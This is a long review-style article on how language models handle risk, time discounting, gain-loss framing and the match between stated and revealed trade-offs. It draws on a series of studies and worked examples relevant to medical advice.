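Of the 29 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most cautious with money, but it gave some of the riskiest advice. GPT-5.4 Mini was almost risk-neutral with money but gave some of the most cautious advice.

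With small prizes, the money gambles were unlikely to predict anything, because most models calculated the expected value and so gave nearly identical answers. Their answers differed once prizes reached $1,000. Grok 4.20 chose a 1% chance of $10 million over a certain $30,000, while Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the $30,000. These differences still did not predict the advice.

Models' survey scores were modestly linked to how often they recommended the riskier option. A one-point difference in score went with a difference of 5.1 percentage points in how often they did so, or about 6.5 percentage points between the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring models. The link disappeared for written advice when models used little or no reasoning. Five newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, fitted the pattern loosely.

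The people who wrote the dilemmas had also taken one of the surveys. Fish and colleagues did not detect a tendency for models to give riskier advice to people who were more willing to take risks. The models did not see the survey scores, so they would have had to infer people's willingness to take risks from the dilemmas or ask about it.

### Cautious bids for an unlimited prize

The St. Petersburg game, an eighteenth-century puzzle, is a different way to check whether a cautious answer reflects a stable attitude. The player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds one dollar to the expected value (½ × $2, then ¼ × $4, then ⅛ × $8), so the total is infinite, yet people offer only small sums to play.

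In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay. The models included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, mostly with reasoning off. In the setting with more random replies, 26 named a finite sum, and the median was $10, which looks like human caution.

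The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, which lowers its expected value to $21. A person who would pay $10 for the unlimited game should pay no more than that for the limited one, which never pays more and sometimes pays less. But 26 of the 28 models bid the expected value of the limited game. Since the median bid for the unlimited game was $10, at least 11 models offered more for the worse game, which clearly violates monotonicity. Doubt that anyone could pay out an unlimited prize could justify the higher bid only if the limited game were also expected to pay prizes that the unlimited one would not.

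Most models seem to have given a customary answer to a famous puzzle and to have calculated when the numbers allowed it. Other variations support this reading. About half the models bid $100 a game, the most they could afford, when told that they had $10,000 and could play 100 times at a fixed price. Thirteen models bid nearly everything whether they were told they had $100 or $10,000 in total. Only five raised their bids moderately with wealth. Huang and colleagues would expect this of people based on earlier research, but they did not put the same questions to a human sample.

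Adding "Imagine you are a human" helped a little. In the setting with the least random replies, the number of human-like patterns rose from 13 to 27 out of 112, while 73 patterns did not change. Asking a model to play a particular person can also make it too cautious. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave two older models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, the age, sex, education, income and city of about 1,300 people and asked them to predict each person's choices between gambles. Both models predicted more caution than the people had shown, and their predictions for Hong Kong and Nanjing were worse in Chinese than in English.

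### When the extra years come later

A third possible reason for choosing the ten certain years is that a patient cares less about the distant future, and the years that the gamble might add come last. If she values each year 8% less than the one before, ten years are worth 7.1 times as much to her as the first year alone, five are worth 4.3 times as much and sixteen 9.2 times. The gamble averages 6.7, so she refuses it, although she judges the probabilities correctly and is neutral about risk once the years are discounted. To test whether she discounts the future, a researcher can keep the length of her life fixed and ask whether she would prefer a pain-free year now or a slightly longer pain-free period later.

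This patient discounts exponentially, so something *t* years away keeps *d*ᵗ of its value, where *d* is 0.92. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to GPT-4o's choices about money, and on that curve something *t* years away would keep 1/(1 + *kt*) of its value.

Hyperbolic discounting can reverse a choice as the payments get closer, and people's answers show the same pattern. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) quotes an observation by Ainslie from 1991: most adults say they would rather have $50 at once than $100 in two years, but almost nobody prefers $50 in four years to $100 in six. Hyperbolic discounting with *k* = 1 produces both answers:

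| | $50, the earlier sum | $100, the later sum |
|---|---|---|
| Four years before the earlier payment | 50/5 = $10 | 100/7 = $14.29 |
| On the day of the earlier payment | 50/1 = $50 | 100/3 = $33.33 |

Exponential discounting cannot produce this reversal. With *d* = 0.7, the later sum is worth $49 on the day the earlier sum of $50 is due. Four years before that day, both are worth 24% as much, so the earlier sum is still slightly ahead. In health, a hyperbolic discounter might plan to quit smoking next year to live longer, then change her mind when next year arrives. An adviser with the same pattern would encourage her plan in one conversation and her change of mind in another.

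### How steeply models discount

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, compared models with people on a standard set of 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. People's discount rate, *k*, was about 0.013 a day, while the models' was below 0.005, three to eight times lower. A payment loses half its value when delayed by 77 days at the human rate, and by 200 days at a rate of 0.005.

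The study centres on the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, and its low discount rates do not show that it is consistently patient. Writing out their reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient but an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. Tak and colleagues found that the fitted choices of a reasoning version of Qwen3 4B implied that it needed a smaller reward for a longer wait. Qwen3 8B required more money for longer waits, as people do, but most of the other models they tested showed no sensible relation between delay and reward. Fish and colleagues point out that if a model's choices do not follow a discounting formula, it is unclear what the best-fitting rate means.

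Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested 30 models on a choice with a right answer. They offered $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and stated a deadline. If the deadline was one to five years away, only the first option could pay out in time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the second about half the time, mainly because of the order of the options. The medical equivalent of this error would be recommending a treatment whose benefits begin in ten years to a patient who expects to live for three. Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 chose correctly in at least 95% of cases, though the smaller Claude models relied on a simple rule that failed at longer deadlines.

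### From money to years of life

The discounting studies all used money. The gambles did too, except for the moral questions about lives saved and the gambles over tokens, computer chips and other goods in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*. The dilemmas Fish and colleagues collected come closest to a patient's situation, but they are broad questions about life, and none involves trading one length of survival for another.

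The results on risk would carry over to longevity only if a model treated a year of life much as it treats a dollar or a token. Some models might, since GPT-5.6 Sol is indifferent to what is at stake, but caution with money does not predict caution in advice, which suggests that other models do not. The model would also have to respond to a small chance of death as it does to the moderate chances in most of these experiments.

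A model may also have good reasons to treat gambles over money and gambles over years of life differently. The long-run argument for following the expected value is that gains and losses average out over many gambles, so it applies better to repeated gambles for $20 than to a patient's single gamble for sixteen years of life.

The discount rates for money almost certainly do not apply unchanged to health. At the human rate of 0.013 a day, a healthy year beginning ten years from now would be worth about 2% of one beginning today, and at the models' rates roughly 5 to 15%. Hardly anyone who valued future health so little would take a daily tablet to prevent a heart attack at seventy, as many people do.

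Money also earns interest, so a model can use an interest rate to compare payments made at different times. When Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3 8B $100 today or $105 tomorrow, it considered whether $100 could earn 5% in a day, called that unrealistic, and after much wavering answered "Indifferent". A year of good health can't be invested, so a model comparing health now with health later has no interest rate to use.

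## Changes of wording and of question format

Coherent answers should stay the same when only the wording or the type of question changes. People's answers often change, and so do those of language models, though some models are much more consistent than others.

### How wording affects people

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known example in 1981. *Five Different Types of Framing Effects in Medical Situation* gives a version in which an outbreak threatens to kill 600 people. Programme A will save 200 of them, while Programme B has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Other readers see the same programmes described by deaths. Under Programme A, 400 people die, while Programme B has a one-in-three chance that nobody dies and a two-in-three chance that everybody does. People tend to choose the certain option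 when they read about lives saved, and the gamble when they read about deaths.

Both programmes save 200 people on average, so a person with a fixed attitude to risk should choose the same one under either wording. A cautious person should choose the certain option, and a bold person the gamble.

A study of lung cancer treatment is closer to the trade-offs that patients face. McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with other chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had the disease and to choose between surgery and radiotherapy. According to *Flipping Patients and Frames*, surgery had a clear advantage over five years in the data but a slightly larger immediate risk.

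All three groups found surgery much more attractive when they read about the probability of living rather than the probability of dying. *Puzzle surgery or radiation*, a popular account, reports that 84% of the physicians chose surgery when they read that 90% of patients survive the first month, and 50% chose it when they read that 10% die in that month.

Positive wording made people more cautious in the outbreak problem but more willing to accept the immediate risk of surgery in the lung cancer problem. *Numbers do not add up* (2021), a paper on how people interpret the lung cancer problem, calls this a reverse pattern. Positive wording therefore does not always favour the safer option.

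McNeil and colleagues also found that surgery was more popular when they named the treatments, and when they gave life expectancy instead of the chances of surviving for various periods. Both changes alter the information as well as the wording, because the word "surgery" brings to mind scars and recovery, and an average lifespan does not show how many patients die early. Only switching between the chances of living and the chances of dying keeps the information the same.

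### The same probability in a request for advice

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested whether similar changes affect advice from language models. They wrote 240 scenarios, divided equally among healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal or consumer disputes. In one, the user is considering a treatment that their doctor recommends for a chronic condition. The gain version gives a 60% chance that the treatment will lead to a positive health outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. A neutral version puts the "estimated probability of a positive outcome" at 60%.

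Each scenario appeared with a 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance of success. The models recommended the action, advised against it or answered "uncertain", and also rated its risk from 1 to 5. Their advice differed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons, but it switched between recommending the action and advising against it in only 0.63%.

| | Any change of advice | Switch between yes and no | Rise in rated risk under loss wording |
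|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 1.98% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.47% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.21% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.21% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.43% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.00% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.11% | 0.12 |

Most of the changes made the advice less favourable under loss wording. In 1,301 comparisons the advice went from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording, and in another 681 it went from "yes" to "uncertain". Together these make up 92% of all the changes. Random variation would have produced changes in both directions.

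Zhang and colleagues also measured the random variation directly by giving three of the models more conversational versions of 32 scenarios several times. Answers disagreed 7.1% of the time when the same wording was repeated and 34.3% of the time between the gain and loss wordings.

The rise in rated risk was largest when success was unlikely, averaging 0.54 points at a 20% chance of success and 0.11 points at 80%. The loss version presents a 20% chance of success as an 80% chance of no benefit, so the larger number is the discouraging one. The wording may therefore matter most for patients considering a treatment that probably won't work.

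Only a quarter of the scenarios directly concern medical advice, and Zhang and colleagues do not give separate results for each domain, so the effect in healthcare could be larger or smaller than the average. The scenarios also leave out how much longer or better the patient might live, so they can't be used to measure exchange rates. With so little information, "uncertain" is often a sensible answer. A shift from "uncertain" to "no" is less alarming than one from "yes" to "no", but it could still put a patient off a treatment her doctor recommends.

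In the conversational versions, instructing the model to rely on the probabilities and ignore the phrasing reduced changes of advice from 34.2% to 22.8%. Putting both probabilities in one sentence, such as a 60% chance that the treatment will help and a 40% chance that it will not, reduced them to 6.7%.

The second remedy is almost guaranteed to succeed, because it turns the gain and loss versions into the same prompt. The remaining 6.7% is ordinary variation between runs. An application could still rewrite users' questions this way, which would make its advice more consistent but not necessarily better.

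People told both the survival and mortality probabilities tend to choose like those told only the survival probability, rather than midway between the two wordings. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, participants who saw both figures leaned towards surgery, as did those who saw only survival figures. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, a systematic review, describes a similar experiment with a choice between a toxic but more effective treatment and a milder one. Negative wording made the toxic treatment less desirable than positive or mixed wording did. The choice of standard wording may therefore influence what patients decide.

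### Whether more information weakens the effect

A model that knows more about the options might depend less on how a question describes them. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested this with four scenarios like the outbreak problem. One involved 600 people facing an outbreak, and the others a reserve fund, municipal equipment and land threatened by wildfire. The safe option always saved a third of what was at risk, while the gamble saved either everything or nothing.

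Each scenario appeared in both gain and loss wording. Before choosing, a model could open up to two, three or four of seven information cards, on subjects such as cost, side effects and the worst case. In another condition, it saw no cards. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option under gain wording than under loss wording.

| | No cards | Up to two | Up to three | Up to four |
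|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Chandramouli and Gernand counted a gap as small if its whole 95% confidence interval lay within ten points of zero. With cards, only 2 of the 18 gaps in the table were small. Including paraphrases of the scenarios raises the number to 6, but that analysis weights some wordings more than others. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o-mini still had gaps of 28 to 66 points.

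Even the reductions may overstate the benefit of information. Most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble, such as delays or extra side effects. A model that read them had good reason to choose the safe option under either wording, so the gap could shrink without the model becoming less sensitive to wording. Going from no cards to two also changed the format of the prompt.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o remained most sensitive in the outbreak scenario, the only one about human lives. With cards, they chose the safe option in 73% and 66% of runs when it meant that "400 people will die for certain", compared with at least 96.7% in every other scenario. The explicit mention of deaths may have caused this, or the scenario may have matched a famous problem in the models' training data. In either case, a model that passes a test about money may fail a similar one about lives.

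The researchers also put the original scenarios to 198 students. When students decided after opening at most one card, they chose the safe option 19 points more often in the gain scenarios than in the loss scenarios. But every student saw the outbreak and the fund only as gains, and the equipment and the wildfire only as losses, so the topic may explain part of the difference.

### Do reasoning models avoid the problem?

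None of the six models in the card experiment reasoned before answering. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) reported that reasoning models are insensitive to gain and loss framing. If so, the results above would be less relevant to many current systems. The study tested 20 models and 360 Americans on three pairs of gambles for money. The models included the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

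Ge and colleagues use "framing" in a different sense. One version of a question offers a choice between an 80% chance of winning $5,000 and a certain gain of $3,500. The other version replaces these gains with losses of the same size. The two versions therefore describe different outcomes, whereas "200 saved" and "400 die" are meant to describe the same one. *The joint effect of framing and defaults on choice behavior* uses the term "reflection effect" for the change in people's choices when real losses replace real gains.

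Ge and colleagues score a chooser as consistent if its preference flips when gains become losses. This has odd results:

| Chooser | When winning | When losing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the expected value | Gamble | Certain loss | Consistent |
| Avoids risk with gains, seeks it with losses | Certain gain | Gamble | Consistent |
| Always avoids risk | Certain gain | Certain loss | Inconsistent |

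The second chooser behaves as people typically do in the outbreak problem but gets a perfect score. The third gets the lowest score, although a steady dislike of risk is coherent. The score therefore doesn't show whether a model would respond to the outbreak problem as people typically do. This way of scoring may also help explain why people scored much better than non-reasoning models.

In the gambling experiment, the leading reasoning models usually chose the option with the higher expected value, for both gains and losses. That should protect them from changes of wording when the expected values differ. But the expected values are equal in the outbreak problem, and the advice scenarios give no amounts from which to calculate them. This may be why Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did well in the gambling experiment, changed its advice in almost a third of the comparisons by Zhang and colleagues. It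 did so in only 14.1% of comparisons in their conversational test, so its sensitivity to wording also seems to depend on the style of the request.

Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated probabilities with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs. The choices of non-reasoning models and most of the smaller open reasoning models changed dramatically, while those of the leading reasoning models changed moderately at most. A medical equivalent would list what happened to previous patients instead of stating the risk.

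Some change is reasonable here, because a short list carries less information than the exact probability. If one patient in ten dies, about 12% of lists of 20 patients contain no deaths.

### How patients phrase their questions

Wording can also affect what a model reports as fact. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. They gave the models summaries of clinical trials and asked questions such as "Does X work for Y?" or "Does X not work for Y?" Another model then judged whether each answer described the treatment as raising, lowering or not changing the medical outcome, or as having an uncertain effect.

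Two answers to the same positive question agreed 76.2% of the time, compared with 72.0% for answers to a positive and a negative question. The phrasing therefore made a small difference, but almost a quarter of the pairs disagreed even when the question was identical.

The difference was larger in four-turn conversations, in which the user kept pressing the same view. Agreement was 78.4% between repeated positive conversations and 70.7% between positive and negative ones. Replacing technical terms with plain language had no significant effect.

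Some of the paired questions differ in content as well as wording. In one version a friend says the treatment worked, and in the other the friend says it did not. The friend's experience is weak evidence about whether the treatment will help the patient, but it does not change what the trials found. If the friend's story leads a model to misreport the trial results, the error can distort a trade-off even if the model's values are stable. For example, if the model reports a smaller benefit, the treatment will seem to offer fewer QALYs.

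### Two checks on stated values

Procedure invariance means that preferences stay the same across types of question, such as a direct comparison and separate valuations. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* tests this with prices. Each model reads a short description of a user, such as one who mainly wants a low fare, and estimates what flights, apartments or hotels are worth to that user.

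Suppose hotel A costs $100 a night and hotel B costs $250. The researcher asks the model how much B's price would have to change for the user to find the two offers equally good. If the model answers that B could cost $40 more, then B is the better offer by $40.

The first check compares this answer with a chain of smaller comparisons. Hotel C costs $180. The model says that C is better than A by $30 and that B is better than C by $25:

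Direct comparison: $40

Chain: $30 + $25 = $55

The two results differ by $15, or about 9% of the average price of A and B.

The second check asks for the most the user would pay for each hotel, without mentioning its price. The model answers $160 for A and $290 for B. Subtracting the actual prices shows how much the user would gain from each:

Hotel A: $160 − $100 = $60

Hotel B: $290 − $250 = $40

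By this method, A is better by $20, which reverses the recommendation from the direct comparison. The two results differ by $60, or 34% of the average price.

The researchers asked each of six models 300 such questions, repeating each question 15 times. They then looked for differences too large to come from the variation between repeated answers.

| | Direct comparison and chain differ | Direct comparison and separate values differ | Separate values reverse the choice |
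|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69% | 85% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53% | 77% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 39% | 83% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 40% | 65% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55% | 88% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6% | 42% | 2.1% |

A difference can be statistically clear but too small to matter, so the researchers also measured the size of the inconsistency. They found the set of values that best fitted all of a model's answers and calculated the typical error that remained. This error was between 1.6% and 6.1% of the average price for flights and apartments, but between 18.9% and 44.9% for hotels. The domains are hard to compare because the hotel questions involved only three types of room, so each value had to fit many more answers.

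Qwen 3.6 27B had the fewest clear disagreements but the largest error for hotels. Its answers must have varied more between runs, which makes contradictions harder to detect, so a low rate in the table does not prove that a model's answers are coherent.

Longer chains tended to be less accurate. In a separate test, the researchers divided a single change, such as a longer flight, into up to 16 steps. The average gap between the chain and the direct comparison grew from 5.7% of the price with two steps to 17.1% with 16 for Claude Opus 4.8, and from 8.3% to 36.2% for GPT-OSS 120B, possibly because models assign a noticeable sum even to a trivial change. The test covered only four changes, but the result is a reason for caution about adding up many small judgments.

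The checks assume that each dollar spent matters equally, so a sensible person on a tight budget could fail them. For example, a tenant who can afford at most $2,000 a month might give that as her maximum for each of two excellent apartments, even though she clearly prefers one. The study also has no human comparison group, and people in Stalmeier's and Lipman's health experiments gave conflicting answers to different types of question too.

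### An illustration with healthy years

Researchers could adapt these checks to health by replacing dollars with healthy years. The answers below are invented to show how this would work.

Suppose a model advises a patient on three possible lives. Each consists of five healthy years, then ten years with a health problem, then death. The problem is back pain in the first life, constant fatigue in the second and severe breathlessness in the third.

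| Question | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| How many healthy years are as good as ten years with back pain? | 8 |
| How many healthy years are as good as ten years with breathlessness? | 5 |
| How many extra healthy years at the start would make the life with breathlessness as good as the life with back pain? | 4.5 |
| How many would make the life with fatigue as good as the life with back pain? | 1 |
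| How many would make the life with breathlessness as good as the life with fatigue? | 2.5 |

The three methods put different values on having back pain instead of breathlessness:

Direct comparison: 4.5 healthy years

Chain: 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 healthy years

Separate values: 8 − 5 = 3 healthy years

Suppose a treatment would replace the breathlessness with back pain but take away four of the patient's five healthy years. The treatment is worthwhile by the direct comparison, since 4.5 is more than 4, but not by the other two methods.

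The calculation treats every healthy year as equally valuable, but some patients who value later years less would still pass. For example, a patient might rate quality of life at 0.8 with back pain and 0.5 with breathlessness, and value each year 8% less than the one before. For this patient, the direct comparison and the separate values both give about 3.2 years.

Other coherent patients would not pass this test exactly. Suppose the utility of *T* healthy years is *T*⁰·⁷, and each year of illness adds 0.8 or 0.5 times what a healthy year would have added at that point. The separate values then differ by about 3.6 years, while the direct comparison gives about 3.1. A gap of half a year is therefore weak evidence of incoherence. The invented model's gap is three times as large and in the opposite direction, so this formula would not explain it.

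A thorough audit would have to repeat each question many times, use several descriptions of the patient, and use a different question for states worse than death.

### When a change of answer is reasonable

People choose their words for reasons, so wording can carry information. A doctor who says that one patient in ten dies, rather than that nine in ten survive, may want the patient to take the danger seriously. A patient who then becomes more cautious may be responding sensibly to what the doctor seems to think.

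The outbreak problem also omits what happens to the other 400 people when it states that "200 people will be saved". *The joint effect of framing and defaults on choice behavior* describes a theory that people respond to this omission. The certain option mentions only the people who are saved, while the gamble includes the chance that nobody is saved.

Suppose a reader takes "200 saved" to mean at least 200 and expects about 250 survivors. The certain option is then better than the gamble, which saves 200 on average. If the same reader takes "400 die" to mean at least 400 and expects only 150 survivors, the gamble is better, so the reader switches options without any change in values. Researchers can prevent this by stating both how many live and how many die in every version.

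This explanation works less well for the advice scenarios. If a treatment has a 60% chance of helping, it has a 40% chance of not helping, so stating either figure also gives the other. The wording might still reveal something about the user. A patient who writes about the chance of failure may be worried, and a good adviser would take that into account, perhaps by asking about it. But she may only be repeating a figure from a leaflet.

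The experiment with instructions suggests that models are not just making sensible inferences of this kind. Zhang and colleagues told the models to base their advice on the probabilities, whether the outcome was phrased positively or negatively. If such inferences explained the whole effect, this instruction should have reduced disagreements to the level between repeated runs, about 7%. The models still changed their advice in 22.8% of comparisons, so more than half of the effect remained.

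The effect of rewriting a whole scenario is harder to judge, because a change of emphasis can also change the meaning. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models which patients to treat first, then rewrote the scenarios to highlight values that favoured the option a model had rejected. This reversed 45% to 58% of the choices. In an example about online content, the same method changes a post's "harmful ideology" to "a contested idea", which many readers would not accept as the same fact. Ordinary paraphrases without this added emphasis still reversed 26% to 34% of the medical choices.

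Prices can also suggest quality. The hotel questions included a half-star room at $1,000 a night, and a reader might assume that such an expensive room has some hidden merit. The question about the most a user would pay gives no such hint, which could explain some of the disagreement.

Researchers could test this defence by telling the model that a coin toss decided the wording. The wording would then carry no information about the patient, the doctor or the treatment, and any remaining difference in the advice would be a framing effect.

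## What models say they value and what their choices imply

A user can ask a model for its priorities, but the answer is a useful guide only if the model follows the same priorities when it chooses. If the model is coherent, the trade-offs it states will match those inferred from its choices, because both are measures of the same values.

The best evidence on whether models' stated values match their choices comes from experiments on medical diagnosis, which measure how a model weighs a missed disease against a false alarm. They don't measure how it weighs years of life against quality of life, but the two questions are related because both kinds of error can shorten patients' lives or harm their health.

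### How costs set a threshold for treatment

Suppose that treating a disease gains a patient two QALYs, and that treating someone who doesn't have it costs 0.1 QALYs in side effects. A missed case is then 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If a patient has the disease with probability *p*, leaving her untreated has an expected cost of *p* × 20, and treating her has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × 1. Treatment is the better choice when *p* is above

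threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

which is 1/21, or 4.8%. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, trace this rule to work by Pauker and Kassirer in 1980.

A model's stated values might make a missed case 20 times as bad as a false alarm, while its choices imply that it is only four times as bad. The model would then treat only patients with a risk above 1/5, or 20%, although its stated values also favor treating those with a risk between 4.8% and 20%. Among 1,000 patients with a 10% risk, 100 have the disease. Leaving all 1,000 untreated would lose 100 × 2 = 200 QALYs from missed cases, while treating them all would lose 900 × 0.1 = 90 QALYs from false alarms.

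We can't tell from the mismatch which ratio is wrong. If the side effects really result in a loss of 0.5 QALYs, a ratio of four would be right, and the model's choices would be better than its statement. Either way, a doctor who relied on the statement would misjudge what the model would recommend.

### Inferring costs from a model's diagnoses

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, reversed this reasoning and inferred costs from the models' choices. They tested GPT-5 (with high and minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical conditions: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants.

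For each patient, the researchers asked the model for the probability of disease in one conversation and for a decision in another, so that neither answer could influence the other. In the second conversation, the model said whether it could make a decision and which diagnosis it would give if it had to. Saying it could not decide counted as deferring, so the model had three choices: diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer.

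The loss function assigns a cost to each mistake and to each deferral. If *F* is the cost of a false alarm, *M* the cost of a missed case, *D* the cost of a deferral and *p* the probability the model gave, the expected costs are

Diagnose: (1 − *p*) × *F*

Rule out: *p* × *M*

Defer: *D*

With *F* = 1, *M* = 4 and *D* = 0.5, a chooser who minimizes expected loss would rule out the disease when its probability is below 12.5%, diagnose it above 50% and defer in between.

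Real choices are noisier, so Yamin and colleagues use a random utility model:

P(choice) = e^(−cost of that choice) / sum of e^(−cost) over all three choices

In the example, for a patient with a 30% risk, the cost of diagnosing is 0.7, of ruling out 1.2 and of deferring 0.5. The formula predicts that the model diagnoses about 35% of the time, rules out 21% and defers 43%. Multiplying *F*, *M* and *D* by ten leaves their ratios unchanged but raises the chance of deferral to 88%. Only the ratios therefore reflect the model's priorities, while the overall size of *F*, *M* and *D* reflects how consistently it chooses. A computer searches for the values of *F*, *M* and *D* that make the recorded choices most likely.

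### How well stated costs explain the decisions

The researchers also asked each model to state the three costs, once for the condition in general and once for individual patients. They then used each set of costs, with the model's own probabilities, to calculate the best decision for every patient, and counted how often the model had made that decision.

| | Costs stated in general | Costs stated for each patient | Costs fitted to the choices |
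|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

Picking one of the three choices at random would match a third of the decisions, so the penalties that GPT-5 stated with minimal reasoning predicted its decisions less accurately than chance. All the models tended to say that a missed case was worse, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied. The imaginary model in the example above does the same.

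The comparison favours the fitted costs because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions that they then counted. Even so, in 4 of the 16 combinations of model and condition, at least one kind of stated cost matched more decisions than the fitted costs did. For heart disease, Llama's stated costs for individual patients matched 68.0% of its decisions, while the fitted costs matched only 49.5%. This can happen because the fitting method maximises the likelihood of the whole set of choices, not the number of exact matches.

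A high share in the last column is also weaker evidence of coherent priorities than it seems. In some settings the models deferred almost every time, and a deferral cost near zero explains that almost perfectly, regardless of their beliefs about the patients.

The questions may have exaggerated the mismatch too. The prompt about costs asked what they "should be" in a clinical decision support system, so a model could have described an ideal rather than its own habits. It also described deferral as sending the patient for further tests, whereas the decision prompt only asked whether the model could decide. A model could assign further tests a low cost and still answer that it can decide. These differences could explain some of the gap in the cost of deferral, but they explain less of the gap between missed cases and false alarms, which both prompts leave to the model's judgement.

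### What changes when the prompt includes a probability

Some of the prompts told the model how likely the patient was to have the disease. In one version, this figure was the model's own earlier estimate, so it added nothing that the model could not have worked out for itself. Fitted costs nevertheless explained many more of the resulting decisions:

| | No probability | Model's own estimate | True probability |
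|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |

Yamin and colleagues calculated the "true" probability from patient records or from networks of symptoms and causes that a clinician specified.

The numbers made the models more consistent, but they also changed the penalties implied by the models' choices. The models deferred less, as though deferring carried a larger penalty. A patient who pastes a risk figure from a leaflet into her question may therefore change how the model weighs her options, as well as adding to its information about her.

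This side effect makes it hard to predict the benefit of better information. The researchers calculated how much the true probabilities should improve each model's decisions if its costs stayed the same. These predictions had a weak negative correlation with the actual improvements (−0.26). With the new costs, the correlation rose to 0.75, partly because those costs were derived from the decisions they were meant to predict.

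### Telling a model which costs to use

A hospital might not care about a model's default priorities if it could replace them. Yamin and colleagues specified in the decision prompt how heavily to weigh missed cases against false alarms, then estimated the weights implied by the model's new choices. They measured progress in doublings. If a model weighs a missed case 2 times as heavily as a false alarm by default and the prompt asks for 8 times, a new weight of 4 times is halfway there. They counted anything from 80% to 120% of the way as on target, which is about 6 to 10.6 times in this example.

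The implied ratios usually moved in the requested direction, but many moved too little or too far. A minority moved in the wrong direction, more often for missed cases than for deferrals. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to land near the target, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was the most likely to fall short. Llama was the most likely to overshoot, and DeepSeek-R1 was the most likely to move in the wrong direction.

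Newer models do better. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), Yamin, Kelly and colleagues applied a similar method to emergency triage, where the choice is whether to send a patient to an emergency department. They tested six models at three levels of reasoning on 1,248 variants of cases written by doctors. The models were the Pro and Flash versions of DeepSeek V4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Fable 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini.

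Without instructions, the models gave moderate to strong priority to avoiding missed emergencies, and the strength of that priority changed with the level of reasoning. The researchers then told the models how bad a missed emergency was compared with an unnecessary referral, from a hundredth as bad to a hundred times as bad. The GPT and DeepSeek models followed these ratios closely when they reasoned, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly adjusted to them when reasoning was off or minimal.

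The Claude models shifted their choices in the instructed direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes. This is a failure of steering, but not always an alarming one, because many doctors would also resist an instruction to treat a missed emergency as one-tenth as serious as an unnecessary trip to hospital.

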